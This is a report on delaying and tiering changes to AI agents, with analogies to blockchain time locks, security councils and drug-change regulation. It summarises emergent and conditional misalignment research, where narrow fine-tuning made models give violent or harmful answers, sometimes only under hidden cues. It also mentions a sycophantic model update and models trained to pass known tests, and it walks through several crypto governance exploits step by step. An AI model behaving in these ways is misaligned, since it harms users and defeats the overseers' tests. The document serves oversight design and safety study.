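L2BEAT grades rollups from Stage 0 to Stage 2, partly by how they handle upgrades. At Stage 1, the security council can upgrade the rollup immediately, but anyone else must give users an exit window of at least seven days. At Stage 2, the window for unwanted upgrades rises to 30 days, and L2BEAT allows an immediate upgrade only for a bug detected on the blockchain.

Polygon zkEVM, a rollup that backs its batches of transactions with mathematical proofs, has a detector of this kind. If somebody can submit two different valid proofs for the same batches, the proof system must have failed, and the rollup goes into an emergency mode without users having to trust anyone's claim that there is a bug.

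A payment record can prove that a booking agent spent €2,300 when its limit was €2,000. Few faults in an AI agent leave such clear evidence. For example, no program can prove that an agent has become too flattering.

L2BEAT also warns that its stages measure how much control a few people have over a rollup, and that a team could easily launch a very unsafe rollup that meets Stage 2. Giving up control makes users safer only once the people in charge are a bigger risk than the bugs. By the same logic, a developer might keep delays short while still finding flaws in a new agent every week, and lengthen them later.

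### Tightening fast and loosening slowly

IPOR makes software for vaults, which are pools of depositors' money that managers invest. The main rule in IPOR's *Timelocks and Execution Delays* is "Tightening security is fast; loosening security is slow." An increase in a delay takes effect at once, while a decrease has to wait. IPOR recommends delays of 14 days for a vault's owner and three days for the manager who configures it. Guardians can cancel a queued change immediately but can't propose one. The program that moves the money has no delay, because it can act only within limits that the slower roles have set. An AI agent's ordinary work could proceed without a delay for the same reason.

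As with OpenZeppelin's time lock, an owner who wants a shorter delay must wait out the existing one. IPOR also prevents the owner from getting around this wait by removing an account from a role and granting the role again with no delay. The contract enforces a minimum delay for each role, and the owner must wait another 14 days to lower that minimum.

A new account in an important role has a separate waiting period before it can act. If the administrator shortens this period, the cut takes effect after

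the larger of 5 days and (old period − new period)

Cutting the period from 14 days to three therefore takes 11 days. A new account then waits three more, so nobody can take the role in less than 14 days. This formula would be too weak for changes to an AI agent. For the first 11 days, counterparties would know only that the delay was about to shrink, and they would have three days left once they learned what the developer wanted to change. If the cut has to wait the full 14 days, anyone who objects to the shorter delay has 14 days to leave before it takes effect.

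Morpho, another vault system, lets managers set a separate delay for each function. Its documentation gives the examples of seven days for connecting the vault to an untested investment and one day for a routine appointment. According to Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App*, a guard called a sentinel can cancel pending changes, lower investment limits and pull money out of an investment without waiting, but can't raise a limit.

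Morpho departs from IPOR's rule in two ways. In its newer vaults, even lengthening a delay usually requires a wait. On one live vault shown in Morpho's *Timelocks*, raising a limit takes three days but permanently giving up a power takes seven, although giving up a power is a form of tightening. The wait may be longer because nobody can reverse the change. Fast tightening is safest when the developer can later undo a mistake through the slow route.

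### How US law sorts changes to medicines

Drug companies in the United States have for years had to wait different lengths of time for different changes. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a section of the federal regulations, sorts changes to an approved medicine by their potential to make it less safe or effective. A change with substantial potential to do so needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one with moderate potential normally needs 30 days' notice, and one with minimal potential only has to appear in the company's next annual report.

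Label changes are asymmetric in the same way as IPOR's delays. A company can add or strengthen most warnings as soon as the FDA receives its notice, but it generally needs approval to remove one. The company initially chooses the tier for a change, but the FDA has 30 days to reply that the change needs approval. In that case, the company can't sell the changed product until the FDA approves the change.

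### A tiered delay for an AI agent

The table applies these ideas to an AI agent. The waits are this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested them.

| Change | Haste harms | Waiting harms | Proposed wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Counterparties with jobs under way | Anyone the agent could hurt, including strangers | None |
| Narrowing its powers | Counterparties who rely on those powers | Anyone the agent could hurt by using them | None if the limit protects others; 14–30 days if it takes something away from counterparties |
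| Repairing a safety fault | Counterparties, if the repair also alters something else | Anyone exposed to the fault | 0–2 days for a filter or a return to a recent version; 7–14 days for a retrained model |
| Improving its abilities | Counterparties whose tests of the old version no longer apply | Customers who would benefit, and the developer | 7–14 days |
| Changing how it treats counterparties | Counterparties who would have refused the new terms | Mainly the developer | 14–30 days |
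| Shortening a delay | Everyone who relies on the delay | The developer, and anyone exposed to later flaws | The full length of the delay it shortens |

The longer waits are based on the time counterparties need. The invoice-checking firm's nine days fall within the range of seven to 14 days. A developer whose counterparties are mostly programs could use the lower end of each range. For changes in treatment, 30 days matches L2BEAT's Stage 2 and gives some warning even to a customer who checks once a month.

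Narrowing an agent's powers doesn't always protect people. If a shop stops its agent from granting refunds, customers are worse off. The immediate route should therefore cover only limits on the agent's power to act against people. Limits on its power to help them, such as by granting refunds, should wait as long as any other change in how the agent treats people.

Going back to a recent version needs little warning, because counterparties have already had a chance to test it. Compound's return to its earlier price feed was an example. The developer should be able to go back only to versions from, say, the past 30 days. Otherwise it could pick whichever old version suited it.

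A wait of up to 14 days for a retrained repair is less harsh than it looks if the developer gives early notice, because the 14 days can pass during retraining. The finished repair then waits only the five days or so that the firm needs to notice and test it. In the meantime, the developer can filter the agent's output or stop the agent.

### When stopping the agent breaks a promise

Being able to stop an agent immediately makes the longer waits tolerable, but stopping it can hurt the people the delay is meant to protect. If a travel agent stops after buying a family's flights but before booking their hotel, the family has nowhere to sleep. Similarly, when guardians pause one of IPOR's vaults, nobody can withdraw from it.

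L2BEAT wants every pause on the rollups it grades either to expire or to be removable by a minority of the security council. If a pause expires, there must also be a gap before the next one, so that nobody can renew it forever. A pause's effect on users depends on what it covers as well as how long it lasts. The standard pause in Optimism's software blocks withdrawals, but users can still act within the rollup, for example to rescue an investment. When L2BEAT wrote, a pause on another rollup, Scroll, could block those actions too.

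An AI agent should not restart automatically when a pause expires, because it may still be dangerous. Instead, the developer should have to return the money and documents of the agent's counterparties and end their contracts. If the danger is low enough, the developer can also choose a milder stop, in which the agent takes no new jobs and finishes or hands over the ones it has.

A developer could get around the delay by stopping the agent tonight and starting a different version tomorrow. A restart should therefore bring back the previous version, and any other version should wait its normal time. The developer could also stop an agent just because its promises had become expensive, for example if it had agreed to sell at a fixed price and the market had risen. A time lock can't prevent this without removing the developer's power to stop the agent, so counterparties need a contract that makes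 the developer pay for it.

### When a developer mislabels a change

The fastest routes are also the most tempting to misuse, as with the shopping agent's supposed "bias" towards cheap products. There seems to be no documented case of a developer misusing a fast route to get an unwelcome change past a time lock, but few AI agents have time locks.

Under US drug law, a company may use the fast route for label changes only to reflect newly acquired information, and may use it to add or strengthen a warning only with sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm (Federal Register, 2008). A developer could have to meet similar conditions to change an agent quickly. Requiring new information would stop it from relabeling a long-advertised feature as a flaw in order to use the fast route.

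If the evidence isn't strong enough, the change moves to a slower tier, as it would at the FDA. A mistaken refusal does less damage under this system than under a single long delay, because the developer can still stop or restrict the agent while the change waits.

Software can classify some changes without anyone having to label them. It can check whether a new spending limit is lower than the old one, or whether a list of permitted recipients has become shorter, and apply the right wait. The more of an agent's limits the developer writes in a form that software can check, the less people have to argue about the developer's motives. Changes to a model's behaviour are harder to classify.

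### Bundled and split changes

A developer could attach a new commission scheme to an urgent security fix and send both through the fast route. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, addresses a similar problem in ordinary software. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, "where technically feasible", provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does, so customers can get the fixes without accepting new features.

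For a time lock, the equivalent rule is that a bundle of changes must wait as long as the change with the longest wait. A developer that adds the commission scheme to its filter would then have to wait at least 14 days to deploy the filter, which gives it a reason to deploy them separately. But if it bundles them anyway, the delay also hurts the people exposed to the fault.

A developer could also avoid a longer wait by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose small increases in an agent's spending limit wait one day and large ones wait 14. The developer could raise the limit from €1,000 to €2,000 in ten steps of €100 and finish in ten days, or in one day if it queued all ten together. To prevent this, the time lock can compare each new limit with the one in force 30 days earlier, so the second step counts as an increase of €200.

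The combined effect of different kinds of changes is harder to judge. Permission to read customers' email and a new rule about sharing data with partner firms may each be harmless alone, but together they let the agent pass private emails to those firms. Someone therefore has to review all the queued changes together.

### Retraining for one purpose can change behaviour elsewhere

A developer can't use retraining to change one behavior in isolation, because retraining adjusts numerical weights that the model uses for many different tasks. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show that narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

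In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. When they then asked the model about other things, its answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money, and calls to wipe out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

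Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it didn't depend on code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set made the model broadly misaligned. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast. Models trained on correct answers stayed normal. When the team mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only once three-quarters of the examples were bad.

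How often the models misbehave varies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests using 168 prompts from outside the training subject, with eight answers to each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for a model fine-tuned on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

A developer repairing a fault is unlikely to train on deliberately bad advice, so those figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary repair. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an ordinary repair in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They trained some models on aesthetic preferences and others on scatological ones, neither of them malicious, and still counted 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned.

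Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, and suggests that it may partly reflect quirks of the training data and tests. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and scored the average shift on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, but the two most recently released models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 0.079 and 0.001. The last score may be low because the training method was applied to less of that model than of the others.

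The evidence shows that the purpose of a retraining run is a poor guide to its effects, though not that every run is dangerous. For example, the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic was meant as an improvement. The table therefore gives repairs and improvements the same wait when both are made by retraining.

### Sorting changes by their tested effects

A developer could instead sort changes by their effect on the agent's behaviour, whatever their purpose. It would agree with its counterparties on a list of behaviours, run the same tests on the old and new versions, and apply a longer wait if any behaviour had shifted by more than a set amount. US drug law allows something similar. A company can ask the FDA to approve a protocol of tests and passing scores for a particular type of manufacturing change, and the FDA may then place changes of that type in a less strict tier.

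Domingues and colleagues measure the shift in each behaviour as

shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

so that it shows how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour the new model has used up. Suppose a booking agent steered customers towards hotels that pay commission in 10% of tests before retraining and in 28% afterwards. The shift is 0.18 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2. If the agreed limit is 0.1, the new version waits the 14 to 30 days for a change in how the agent treats counterparties, even if the developer calls it a safety repair.

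The limit can't be much lower than that. When the researchers tested the same fine-tuned model on different random samples of questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically about 0.07, so a limit of 0.05 would often flag models that hadn't changed.

The tests also have to score each behaviour separately. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that most researchers use, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those eight questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination.

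A more serious weakness is that some models misbehave only in situations that resemble their training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions with and without a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With a cue |
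|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions a class |

The third row matters most for repairs because it simulates a developer finding a misaligned model and training the fault away. Wang and colleagues had needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring misaligned answers down to 0.1%. But they measured this with ordinary questions, which could have missed any remaining misalignment.

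The remaining fault was also rare, appearing in 0.41% of answers. At that rate, a test of 100 answers has only a 34% chance (1 − 0.9959^100) of producing at least one misaligned answer, even if the tester has thought of the right cue.

Examining a model's internal activity might reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity linked to toxic characters. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural tests still showed 0% misalignment. This check requires access to the model's internals, so counterparties would have to rely on the developer or an auditor. The developer could also train a model to pass any test the developer knows in advance, so an outsider should keep some of the test questions secret.

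Developers should therefore be more willing to lengthen a wait after a failed test than to shorten it after a passed one. A retrained model that fails could go straight to the slowest tier. One that passes might wait seven days instead of 14. It should still wait, because the invoice-checking firm can use that time to try the new version on its own old invoices, which may contain a cue that nobody else thought to test.

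## Who may skip the wait in an emergency, and can counterparties still rely on it?

Even a carefully tiered delay will sometimes hold back a repair that almost everyone wants immediately. Stopping the agent in the meantime doesn't always help, because some people may depend on it. An emergency route solves this, but if the developer alone decides what counts as an emergency, counterparties must again trust the developer's good faith. Many rollups therefore let a security council decide.

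### How a security council works

A council usually acts through a multisig, a smart contract that carries out an instruction only when enough members have signed it. L2BEAT requires at least eight members and 75% approval, so six of eight must sign. It counts all addresses belonging to one company as a single member, and it wants the members' names or pseudonyms to be public.

For an AI agent, the developer would send the members the exact new version and evidence of the emergency. Each member would check both and sign the version's fingerprint, and the time lock would apply that version once six members had signed.

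Buterin (2025) adds in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* that at least three of the eight members must come from outside the organisation that runs the system. The organisation then has at most five seats, one short of the six signatures needed to approve an emergency change, so the three outsiders can together block any such change by refusing to sign. It is hard to be sure that the outsiders are independent, though, because identity checks can't show whether a member is secretly acting for somebody else (*Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*).

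The high threshold also lets three members block a repair everyone needs, perhaps just by being unreachable. In guidance published by OpenZeppelin, Lewellen describes a tool that Optimism uses to remove inactive members while keeping the threshold at 75%.

Inaction by the council is more dangerous when users rely on it to rescue them. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how this could have led to theft on Optimism's main rollup. The foundation behind the rollup could switch off the public system for disputing false claims, then make a false claim itself. The council had seven days to overturn the claim, but needed ten of its 13 members to do so. The foundation could have stolen every deposit by bribing four members to do nothing. If overturning the claim had required all 13 members, bribing one would have been enough.

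A council for an AI agent should therefore be able to speed up a change, but counterparties should never have to rely on the council to block one. If its members do nothing, the change waits out the full delay. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed a similar test for rollups, whose guarantees would have to hold even if the council were permanently inactive. A counter-proposal was to apply this test only at Stage 2, the top grade, on the grounds that it was too strict for Stage 1, the middle one.

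### Buterin's calculation

Buterin calculated when letting a council override a rollup's software makes the rollup safer, given that its proof system (the software that checks claims about who owns what) might have a bug.

He assumes that each council member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken". A broken member signs things they shouldn't and fails to sign things they should. With eight members and a threshold of six, the binomial formula gives two results:

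chance that at least 3 of 8 are broken, so the council can't fix a bug = 3.81%

chance that at least 6 of 8 are broken, so the council can do harm by itself = 0.0023%

If the proof system fails with probability q, then

chance of failure with the council = 3.81% × q + 0.0023%

chance of failure with code alone = q

Buterin also considers a weaker arrangement, in which any four of seven members can overrule the software. This arrangement fails 0.27% of the time, however good the software is. The table shows the results of his formulas for four values of q.

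| Chance that the software fails | Four of seven in full control | Six of eight can override | Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

The six-of-eight council is better than code alone if the software's chance of failure is above about 0.0024%. Full control by four of seven is best only if that chance is above about 7%.

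The rate for AI agents is far higher than one in 41,000. OpenAI had to withdraw one of the five major updates it made to GPT-4o in about a year. On these numbers, an agent's users would be much safer with a council that can approve emergency repairs.

The weak point is the assumption that members fail independently. Buterin acknowledges that they could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that one attack captures the whole council, the council makes the system safer only when the software's chance of failure is above about 1.04%, more than 400 times the threshold for independent failures. Outside members from different companies and countries make such a joint failure less likely.

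### Speed

L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reports that actions by Arbitrum's council take at least 24 hours on average. The council's 12 members are elected, nearly all are technically skilled, and they check proposals with their own tools. This makes them hard to trick into signing something malicious, but also slow. A similar council would have added about a day to OpenAI's first repair of GPT-4o.

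L2BEAT therefore recommends giving somebody faster, such as the rollup's operator, the power to pause, and using the council for immediate upgrades only where a pause doesn't help. It also warns that an attacker could manufacture an emergency to rush council members into approving a malicious change. Buterin's answer to slow councils is again to let any single member extend the wait.

Members of Scroll's now-defunct council often found mistakes in the instructions that the company had prepared for them, and one check uncovered a wrongly assigned permission. An AI agent's council could likewise read a new filter or instruction in a few hours, but it couldn't read a retrained model's weights, and testing the model properly takes days. The emergency route should therefore normally cover only changes that the members can check in the time available.

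### Beanstalk: an emergency vote with borrowed money

Beanstalk, an Ethereum service that issued a digital currency, had no emergency council. Its `emergencyCommit` function let anyone carry out a proposal that was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. Stephens explains in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* how an attacker met both conditions in April 2022.

1. On 16 April, the attacker deposited enough tokens to submit two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine, which drew attention away from the other.
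2. The second proposal told Beanstalk to run the code at a certain address. There was no code at that address yet, so voters had nothing to read.
3. A day later, the attacker borrowed over $1 billion through a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.
4. The attacker deposited the money in Beanstalk, which gave it about 79% of the votes, and called `emergencyCommit`. The proposal sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, who repaid the loan.

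Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that about $77 million in users' assets was stolen on 17 April, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. Halborn's hack series *Explained* puts the total loss at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Stephens puts the total at $182 million and the amount kept at about $80 million, and says the rest went to loan repayments, fees and poor exchange rates.

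The one-day wait worked as designed, but it didn't help people who couldn't see what change was coming. The vote failed as a safeguard because Beanstalk counted deposits at the moment of the decision. Its ordinary procedure closed voting before carrying out a proposal, so a last-minute deposit had no effect there. Stephens recommends counting only the votes that people held at a fixed earlier point. If an AI agent's customers vote on emergencies, the developer should likewise count only those who were customers before the announcement, or somebody could create thousands of accounts overnight to sway the vote.

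### Powers that the delay doesn't cover

An attacker doesn't need the emergency route if another power has the same effect. According to The Defiant's *Upcx Suffers Major Security Breach, $70 Million in UPC Tokens Drained* (2025), an attacker took 18.4 million tokens from the payment platform UPCX on 1 April 2025. Halborn's *Explained* entry says the cause was probably one stolen private key. The attacker used it to replace a contract's code, then called the `withdrawByAdmin` function. If UPCX had a time lock, it didn't stop the holder of that key.

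Scroll is a clearer example of a power outside the usual safeguards, though it involved overcharging rather than theft. L2BEAT reports that the company could still adjust certain settings without its council. Over six days it raised two settings that determine users' fees, and users paid far too much. The council was formally responsible for protecting users but had no way to monitor these changes. The company later removed the council. L2BEAT thought such a decision should have gone to a public vote and waited at least 30 days instead of the usual seven.

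An emergency route can also fail as a check on a delayed one when the same people control both. Arbitrum once let any nine of its 12 council members upgrade the system immediately, and any seven of the same 12 upgrade it after a delay. According to a proposal on Tally, the group of nine was supposed to stop malicious upgrades by the group of seven. But if seven members agreed on a malicious upgrade, only five would be left to oppose it, too few to reach nine signatures.

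For an AI agent, such powers might include the password to its hosting account, a dashboard for editing its instructions, or the right to choose which model answers a request. The developer should list every power that can change the agent's behaviour and the wait for each. A counterparty can rely only on the shortest wait on the list.

### Drift: signatures collected in advance

In 2026, attackers took over the security council of Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the council's five members could make a change with no delay. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes how the attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited over $1 million of their own money to build trust.

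They then got two members to sign transactions that the members didn't understand. A signature on Solana normally expires quickly if nobody uses it. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the attackers used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. The signatures became useless when Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, but the attackers had collected new ones by 30 March.

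On 1 April the attackers submitted the signed transactions and became Drift's administrators. They made a worthless token count as valuable collateral, removed the limits on withdrawals, and took about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes. In *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana*, Garcia (2026) reports that industry experts suspected North Korea.

On Buterin's assumptions, the chance that at least two of five members are compromised is 8.1%, about 3,500 times the chance that at least six of eight are. The real difference is probably smaller, since one trick can fool several people. L2BEAT wrote in July 2026 that social engineering had not yet succeeded against security councils. Drift's group was a council in name but would have failed L2BEAT's requirements for size and approval.

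BlockSec thinks a time lock would have given people a chance to notice the takeover and block it. A council that can skip the delay removes that chance, so it needs other protections. Its approvals should expire within hours, and each should specify one exact version of the agent. Changes to the council's membership or powers should always wait the full delay.

### Arbitrum's freeze

In another theft seventeen days later, an emergency power worked well but still worried people. On 18 April 2026, attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by staked ether. They moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum.

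Arbitrum's Security Council can upgrade the rollup's contracts immediately. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council added a function that could act in the name of any address, used it to move the stolen ether out of the thief's account, and removed it again, all in one transaction. The announcement dates this to 11:26 p.m. US Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day, so the council must have acted on the evening of the 20th.

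Most of those who replied praised the result, but several asked what would stop the council from using this power in a less clear case. They wanted written criteria for emergencies, limits on what the council may do, and a report after each use. Travers Smith also notes that many users may not have known the council could move their assets.

The council left the next decision to Arbitrum's token holders, since only their vote could release the ether. They approved its release to a fund for the victims with 90.96% support, as The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports. But a court order of 1 May blocked the release, because people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea also claimed the money. A court later allowed a vote on moving the ether while the case continued, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote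 to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

An AI agent's council could have the same problem if it can approve any change. Counterparties would find it easier to rely on a council that could approve only repairs to a described flaw, and could never use an emergency to raise prices, widen data sharing or shorten a delay.

### Making the exception expensive

Economists have studied a similar problem in monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation is tempted to break the promise later to boost the economy, so it may hand the decision to a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. But that banker may react too little to a severe shock. In Susanne Lohmann's model (*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, 1992), the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The best penalty is above zero but low enough that the government would accept it in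 extreme times. The banker knows this, and at those times gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

A developer could copy this by depositing a bond that it forfeits to its counterparties whenever it skips the wait. Nobody would have to judge whether the emergency was real, because the developer would skip the wait only when waiting would cost it more than the bond.

However, the developer compares the bond only with its own losses. Suppose a flaw does €10,000 of harm a day, the delay is seven days, and the developer bears a quarter of the harm. Skipping the wait would prevent €70,000 of harm but save the developer only €17,500. If the bond were larger than that, the developer would rather leave the flaw in place. But a €17,500 bond wouldn't deter a developer that could earn €100,000 by betraying its customers.

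The bond works better if a reviewer returns it after a genuine emergency. Suppose the reviewer judges nine cases out of ten correctly. An honest developer then expects to lose a tenth of the bond, so the bond can be as high as €175,000 before the developer prefers to wait. A dishonest developer expects to lose nine-tenths of it, so the bond can deter betrayals worth up to €157,500, nine times as much as without review, while still allowing the same repair.

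### Checking the emergency first

Marina Halac and Pierre Yared's *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020) studies how one party should set rules for another that knows more about what is needed but always wants to go further than is best, when the facts can be checked at a cost. An example is a ministry that knows its own needs but tends to overspend. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. The ministry can spend freely up to the limit. To spend substantially more, it must request an audit, and it gets the efficient amount if the audit confirms the need. When audits cost more, auditing only mid-sized requests can be better.

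Stopping an AI agent or reducing its power to hurt people would fall below the limit and need no permission. To install a repair without the normal wait, the developer would have to convince an independent reviewer, such as a security council.

An emergency route is most useful when the normal wait is long, because the council's check also takes time. If the council needs 24 hours, a repair that would otherwise wait seven days takes effect six days sooner. If the normal wait is two days, the repair takes effect only one day sooner, which may not justify the trouble and the risk of a bad approval.

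The two ideas can work together, with illustrative figures for the time limits.

1. The developer stops or restricts the agent if that would reduce the harm.
2. It deposits the bond and sends the council the new version, a description of the flaw and the evidence.
3. If three-quarters of the members approve, the time lock accepts that version and no other. The approval expires if nobody uses it within 24 hours.
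4. Within 14 days, the developer publishes its reasons, and a reviewer who isn't on the council decides whether the emergency was real.
5. The reviewer returns the bond or pays it to the counterparties. After an adverse finding, the developer can't use the route again for, say, six months, except to repair the same flaw.

The repair stays in place after the approval expires. The separate reviewer matters because council members who approved a change have a reason to defend it later. Regulators that claimed good cause to skip notice often failed to follow up, so the bond should stay locked until the review is finished.

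### Sealed announcements

Some repairs don't need to skip the wait if the announcement doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers. A developer can commit to a repair while keeping it secret.

1. It adds a long random string to the file that contains the repair and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. Changing even one character would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file.
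2. It publishes the fingerprint, which starts the delay.
3. When the delay ends, the time lock accepts only a file that matches.
4. Once the repair is working, the developer publishes the file and the random string so that anyone can check them.

Without the random string, an attacker who suspected that the repair was a one-line instruction could guess it by computing the fingerprints of likely instructions until one matched.

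The upgrade contract of the rollup zkSync Era allowed upgrades whose content didn't appear on the blockchain before they took effect. OpenZeppelin (2024), which audited the contract, calls these "shadow upgrades". The security council could also carry out a scheduled upgrade without waiting. The auditors warned that the minimum delay could be set to zero, which would leave users no time to withdraw. The developers replied that it was zero for now so that they could react quickly to emergencies.

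With a sealed announcement, counterparties know that a change is coming and when, and that the developer can't swap in a different one at the last minute. Sealing the announcement also makes the wait less dangerous. In the earlier example, it would keep the chance of irreversible harm over seven days close to 13% instead of 79%, unless attackers found the flaw themselves.

But counterparties can't judge a sealed change because they can't read it, and Beanstalk's users had the same problem. A cautious counterparty has to leave or suspend its business for every sealed change, even though most may be harmless.

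When counterparties can't read a repair before it takes effect, trusted reviewers can do some of the checking for them. On the rollup Taiko, emergency proposals need approval from seven of nine council members and have no delay. The proposals stay encrypted until they take effect, but the members can decrypt them. L2BEAT likes the idea, though it found that Taiko's tools made the encrypted proposals hard to check. A developer could combine this kind of review with a delay by publishing the repair's fingerprint, letting the council read and test the repair during the wait, and publishing the members' verdict. Counterparties would then rely on the council's judgement instead of their own.

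The developer must also reveal every sealed change by a fixed date, including those it cancelled. Otherwise it could publish fingerprints of a dozen versions and later apply whichever suited it best.

### Laws that require prompt repairs

A developer may also have a legal duty to act before its delay ends. Three European Union laws matter most here.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Main date |
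|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | High-risk AI systems | Immediate corrective action if a system breaks the Act's rules | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Software and connected devices sold in the EU | Repair of vulnerabilities without delay | 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products, including software and AI | Compensation for harm caused by defects | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

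Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not normally to the provider of an ordinary booking agent. A provider with reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate and inform the authorities. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

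Because disabling the system is one of the options, a provider with an override delay may be able to comply by stopping the agent at once and repairing it after the delay. That may not be appropriate if stopping the agent would itself endanger people, in which case the provider needs an emergency route to skip the delay.

The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to repair vulnerabilities promptly, in relation to the risk, is harder to reconcile with a time lock. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act covers an agent sold as software, along with any online processing the software needs, but may not cover an agent offered purely as an online service. The Act also lets a manufacturer delay publishing the details of a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install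 the update, if publishing sooner would be too risky. A time lock reverses that order if the developer must publish the details before the update, but not if a sealed announcement is enough.

The Product Liability Directive can make waiting expensive, though it doesn't forbid it. People can claim compensation for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update within its control. A developer might argue that the time lock took the update out of its control, but a court may not accept this, since the developer chose the time lock.

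A developer should therefore state in advance that changes required by law can skip the wait. This exception needs the same checks as the others, because a developer could claim that almost any change was legally necessary. Counterparties can verify an order from a regulator. If the developer has only its own reading of the law, it should still have to convince the council.

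## Can one length satisfy both sides?

With an emergency route, a developer has at least two waits to set, and counterparties have to trust whoever decides which one applies. A single delay for every change would avoid that problem, but it can work only if

least time counterparties need ≤ longest time the worst plausible flaw can safely wait

The delay has to give users time to notice a change, judge it and leave, but still let the developer fix a bug before it does serious harm. A participant in the forum thread *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* raised the second concern when questioning fixed delays of 7 or 30 days, since a bug might let an attacker drain a rollup's funds in a few days.

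When the harm is irreversible, the longest safe wait depends on how much risk people will accept. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance each day of leaking a passport scan, and everyone involved will accept at most a 5% chance of a leak during the wait. The longest safe wait is ln(0.95) ÷ ln(0.98), or about two and a half days. The invoice-checking firm needs nine days, so no single delay can satisfy both requirements. A two-day delay would work if every counterparty were a program whose owner could test a new version and switch within a day. But if the announcement reveals the flaw and raises the daily chance of a leak to 20%, the longest safe wait drops to less than six hours.

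Someone also has to decide which flaws are plausible. Compound's users took 168,000 tokens within hours, so almost any wait would be unsafe for a service that might have a similar bug.

If the developer can stop the agent at once, a repair can wait for as long as customers can manage without the agent. A firm that can check its invoices by hand for two weeks could accept a nine-day delay, but a family halfway through a trip might not manage without an agent for even one night.

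### A model of the two costs

When no delay passes the test, the developer has to compare the drawbacks of different delays. The model below is this report's own illustration, and all its figures are invented.

yearly cost = kD + E × e^(−D/τ)

- D is the delay in days.
- k is the waiting harm that each day of delay adds in an average year.
- E is the expected yearly loss from unwelcome changes if nobody could leave.
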